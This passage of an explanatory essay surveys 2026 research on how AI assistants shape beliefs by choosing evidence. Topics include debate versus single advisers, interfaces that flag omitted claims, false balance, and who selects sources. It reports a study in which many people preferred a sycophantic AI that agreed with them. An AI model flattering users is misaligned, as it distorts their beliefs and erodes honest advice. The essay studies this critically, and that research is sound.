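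The advantage of hearing both sides was clear only among people with mainstream views. Sceptics improved by 7 points after a debate and by 5 points after hearing from a single AI, and their final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two.

Debate also brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, although not very close. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome (1 if they were right, 0 if they were wrong), so lower is better. The score was 0.335 when a single AI argued one side and 0.231 when people heard both sides in a debate. Someone who claimed no knowledge and always reported 50 per cent confidence would score 0.25, which is better than the people who heard one side and only slightly worse than those who heard both.

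*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent after a debate but did not improve with a single AI adviser. The debate group began below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so part of its gain could have come from people abandoning a mistaken first impression without learning much. The improvement was smaller and not statistically significant on a related claim that the debate hadn't covered.

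### Listing what the answer omits

An assistant could leave its answer unchanged and show the omissions beside it. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that breaks research papers and an AI's answer into separate claims, then marks the papers' claims that the answer left out and the answer's claims that lack support. They tested it with 26 researchers at NASA, who edited AI-written texts about Mars exploration. Each person used the interface for one task and ordinary source citations for another.

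The new interface lowered trust in the AI from 4.2 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale, but people kept just as much of the AI's text. They also found it harder to use, and one called it cluttered. More than half mentioned a lack of time, since the researchers had suggested spending about 20 minutes on each task. Although the interface showed the actual omissions, the result resembles those for warning labels, which lowered trust with no detectable change in behaviour. However, the experiment measured editing, not belief, and had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate effect.

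Displaying missing evidence helps only if people read it. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), people looked up yes-or-no questions, and the researchers noted which answer each search result supported. Among results that gave only one answer, "yes" was about twice as common as "no", so random clicking would have sent about 67 per cent of clicks to "yes" results. The actual share was 97 per cent. Putting contrary studies in the answer itself, as Leung and Urminsky's chatbot did, is probably safer than putting them behind a link.

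Listing the sources an assistant used doesn't show readers which ones it left out. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) compared several ways of displaying citations and found that a permanent sidebar made people agree more with the claims they were reading about. If the citations are real but one-sided, such a sidebar could make selection neglect worse.

### When balance misleads

Giving both sides equal space is a mistake when the evidence is lopsided. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) calls this *false balance*, the presentation of opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. Suppose that only two of ten studies link eggs to cancer, and that the studies are as informative as in the earlier example. A user who starts at 50 per cent and takes what they see at face value would reach these beliefs:

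| What the assistant shows | User's belief that eggs are harmful |
|---|---|
| The two supporting studies | 84% |
| Two supporting and two contrary studies | 50% |
| All ten results | 0.6% |

The balanced answer is better than the one-sided one but still badly wrong. It would look the same if eight of the ten studies had found harm, in which case the user should be 99.4 per cent sure. The user needs the proportion, which an assistant could give in one sentence, such as "Two of the ten studies I found support this." If there are too many studies to describe, a random sample would show roughly the right proportion. Random examples also helped people more than deliberately contrary ones in Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle.

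Counts can also mislead, because four of ten papers may be about the same patients, and one large trial can be stronger evidence than several small surveys. An assistant that reports only a count could therefore replace selection neglect with correlation neglect, unless it groups related papers and describes their quality.

Telling a model to cover "both sides" of everything, including settled questions, could introduce false balance, an error that some models now avoid. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether models retreat to false balance when a user doubts established science, and found that they didn't. But some resisted only by accident, and their resistance didn't carry over reliably to other subjects or to later turns of a conversation.

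### Whether people would keep using it

People don't seem to mind broader answers. Leung and Urminsky's participants rated them as no less useful or relevant than narrow ones, and 84 per cent of 101 people said they would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button. But each participant saw only one version of an answer, so we can't tell from these ratings which version they would choose.

Many people prefer an AI that agrees with them when they can compare it with others. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic one was the choice of 55 per cent, who tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful. Naveed and Fain's objective chatbot got the worst ratings,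 yet people talked to it for about as many turns as to the sycophantic ones.

These results are compatible if people dislike being opposed rather than being given extra information. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, gave 83 people a chatbot that supported their view, opposed it or presented both sides. People who used the opposing chatbot changed their opinions most in a later discussion with another person, but they also tended to lose trust in the chatbot. An assistant could lose less trust by adding the contrary studies in a friendly tone without telling users that they are wrong. The experiments so far haven't varied breadth of information and tone separately. They also rely on ratings and choices made soon after a conversation, so they can't show whether people would return to a more agreeable product over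 several months.

### Who picks the missing evidence

An assistant that adds missing evidence still has to decide which evidence to add. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* argues that every search algorithm filters and ranks, so all search results are biased in some sense. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared AI and traditional search on 11,000 real queries and found that different systems can return quite different sets of sources for the same query.

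Broadening therefore can't remove selection, but it can make selection depend less on what the user believes. If an assistant gives the same ten studies to everyone who asks about eggs, a worried user and an unworried one at least start from the same evidence. But a bad choice of studies would mislead both in the same direction, and they could no longer discover the problem by comparing answers. An outside researcher could check the selection more easily, though, by comparing one list with the literature instead of guessing what the assistant shows each kind of user.
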